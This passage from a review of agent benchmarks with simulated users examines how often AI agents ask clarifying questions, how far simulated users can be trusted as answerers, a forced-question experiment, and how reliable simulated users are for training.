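| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | −0.240 |
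| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | −0.500 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | −0.095 |

Users left out requirements mostly on information tasks, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of those runs. All nine models asked more often on action tasks.

Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about none of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about an omitted requirement, compared with 42% of DeepSeek's 65.

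Not all of the other 76% were needless. On action tasks, when the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm. When the user told them to go ahead, they asked in 16%. A confirmation request is usually about something the user has already stated, so the 53% includes both repeated questions and requests for permission that the user wanted. Labeling each question by its purpose would separate the two.

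### When the answer is the problem

The simulated user added details missing from the original task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%. Average completion was 0.14 in runs with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in other runs where the agent asked a question. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. When given the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

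The added details are partly deliberate, because GPT-5.6-terra had instructions to answer in character whenever the original task left something open. A real person would also have preferences that the test's designers never listed. But the checker scores the result against the original task, so an agent that follows a newly stated preference can lose points. Contradictory answers, by contrast, are errors by the simulated user.

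The last column of the table is positive for four models and negative for five, but it doesn't show whether asking caused those differences. Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but an agent may still ask more often when a particular user's request is confusing. Some of the largest differences also come from only a few tasks, five for Grok and nine for Muse Glimmer.

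Li and colleagues tested the effect of asking directly by rerunning GPT-6 Astra with the same opening requests and requiring it to ask at least one question before it acted.

| Runs | Asked at least once | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Information, original instruction | 21% → 100% | 0.762 → 0.776 |
| Information, rewritten | 23% → 100% | 0.582 → 0.549 |
| Action, original instruction | 25% → 100% | 0.583 → 0.472 |
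| Action, rewritten | 53% → 100% | 0.278 → 0.285 |

Across all the rewritten instructions, completion fell from 0.434 to 0.421. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.042 to +0.018, so there was no clear effect either way. Each run took 9.5 more steps on average. Showing the agent the user's profile instead of making it ask did not recover the loss either.

The largest drop was on action tasks with the original instruction, where the agent already had everything it needed. Five of the 36 runs changed from success to failure, and one changed from failure to success. In all five, the simulated user answered the agent's question with a new constraint, such as a different year or a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed it and submitted nothing. A needless question can therefore make a task fail as well as waste the user's time, though real users might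 invent such constraints less often.

The experiment covers one model and forces it to ask a question before it has seen a page. HiL-Bench showed that an agent often has to explore before it can tell what is missing, so a forced opening question often comes too early. The result is a good reason not to force questions, but the experiment doesn't measure the value of asking at the right moment.

### How simulated users compare with people

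In PersonaCUABench, the simulated user also rates the result from 1 to 5. One cautious older user asked to agree on a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax and DeepSeek both prepared the offer and stopped without sending it, but the user gave MiniMax a 5 and DeepSeek a 2.

Two people rated 990 of the benchmark's results to check the simulated user's satisfaction scores. Each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time and came within one point almost 80% of the time. The simulated scores can therefore support a rough comparison between agents, but they are a weak basis for judging whether a particular question annoyed the user.

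Zhou and colleagues (2026), as cited by Li and colleagues, replaced the simulated customers in an existing test of tool-using agents with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, and gave more complete information at the start than the people did. If this is generally true, agents need to ask questions more often in practice than tests with simulated users suggest.

The phone benchmarks also used human judges, but mainly to check the automatic scoring. Three experts annotated 100 AmbiBench runs, and four rated 26 KnowU-Bench runs. InquireMobile's ratings from members of the public are an exception, but they don't isolate the effect of the questions.

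None of these tests measures how long people take to answer or how many questions they would accept in a day. Developers need these figures to decide how much to penalize a question. In the earlier photo example, where a question took 1 minute, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure. If the interruption takes 5 minutes, because the user has to find their place again in other work, the threshold falls to 70%. An agent that is 80% sure should therefore ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

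How often an agent should ask probably also varies between people. In PersonaCUABench, stops that the user had requested accounted for 20.2% of the runs that lost points with expert users and 3.5% of those with young users. These users are invented, so the figures are not evidence about real experts or young people, but they show that a test with only one kind of user can miss differences in how much control people want.

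### Does a perfect answerer teach agents to ask too much?

A simulated user that always has the right answer makes questions more rewarding in training than they will be in practice. Under the earlier rule, the agent should ask when p, its own chance of being right, is below h − q/L. With q/L at 0.05, training with a perfect simulated user (h = 1) teaches the agent to ask whenever p is below 0.95. If real users are right 80% of the time, the threshold should be 0.75. An agent trained with the perfect user would still ask when it is 85% sure, and would lose an average of 5 minutes instead of the 3 it would lose by acting alone.

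Agents seem to adjust to how reliable the answers are, since the CIGAsk model asked much less often after training with an unreliable simulated user.

Training with a user who always answers correctly doesn't by itself encourage pointless questions, because even a small penalty for asking makes them the worse choice. Agents ask unnecessary questions when they have some doubt, and they ask more of them if training doesn't penalize questions or if every training instruction is missing information.

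Faulty simulated users can have the opposite effect. An agent rewarded for the original task in PersonaCUABench would sometimes lose reward because a simulated user's answer misled it, and it could learn to avoid questions that a real user would have answered well.

A simulated user should be reliable about its own preferences, such as which photo to delete, but unsure about the interface, such as what an icon does. Training could then reward the agent for asking about the photo and for checking the icon itself. Adding random errors to the simulated user's answers would bring their average reliability closer to that of real people, but it would not teach the agent which questions to ask. The simulated user should also sometimes reply slowly or answer "I don't know". Developers could set these rates from recordings of people using the agent.
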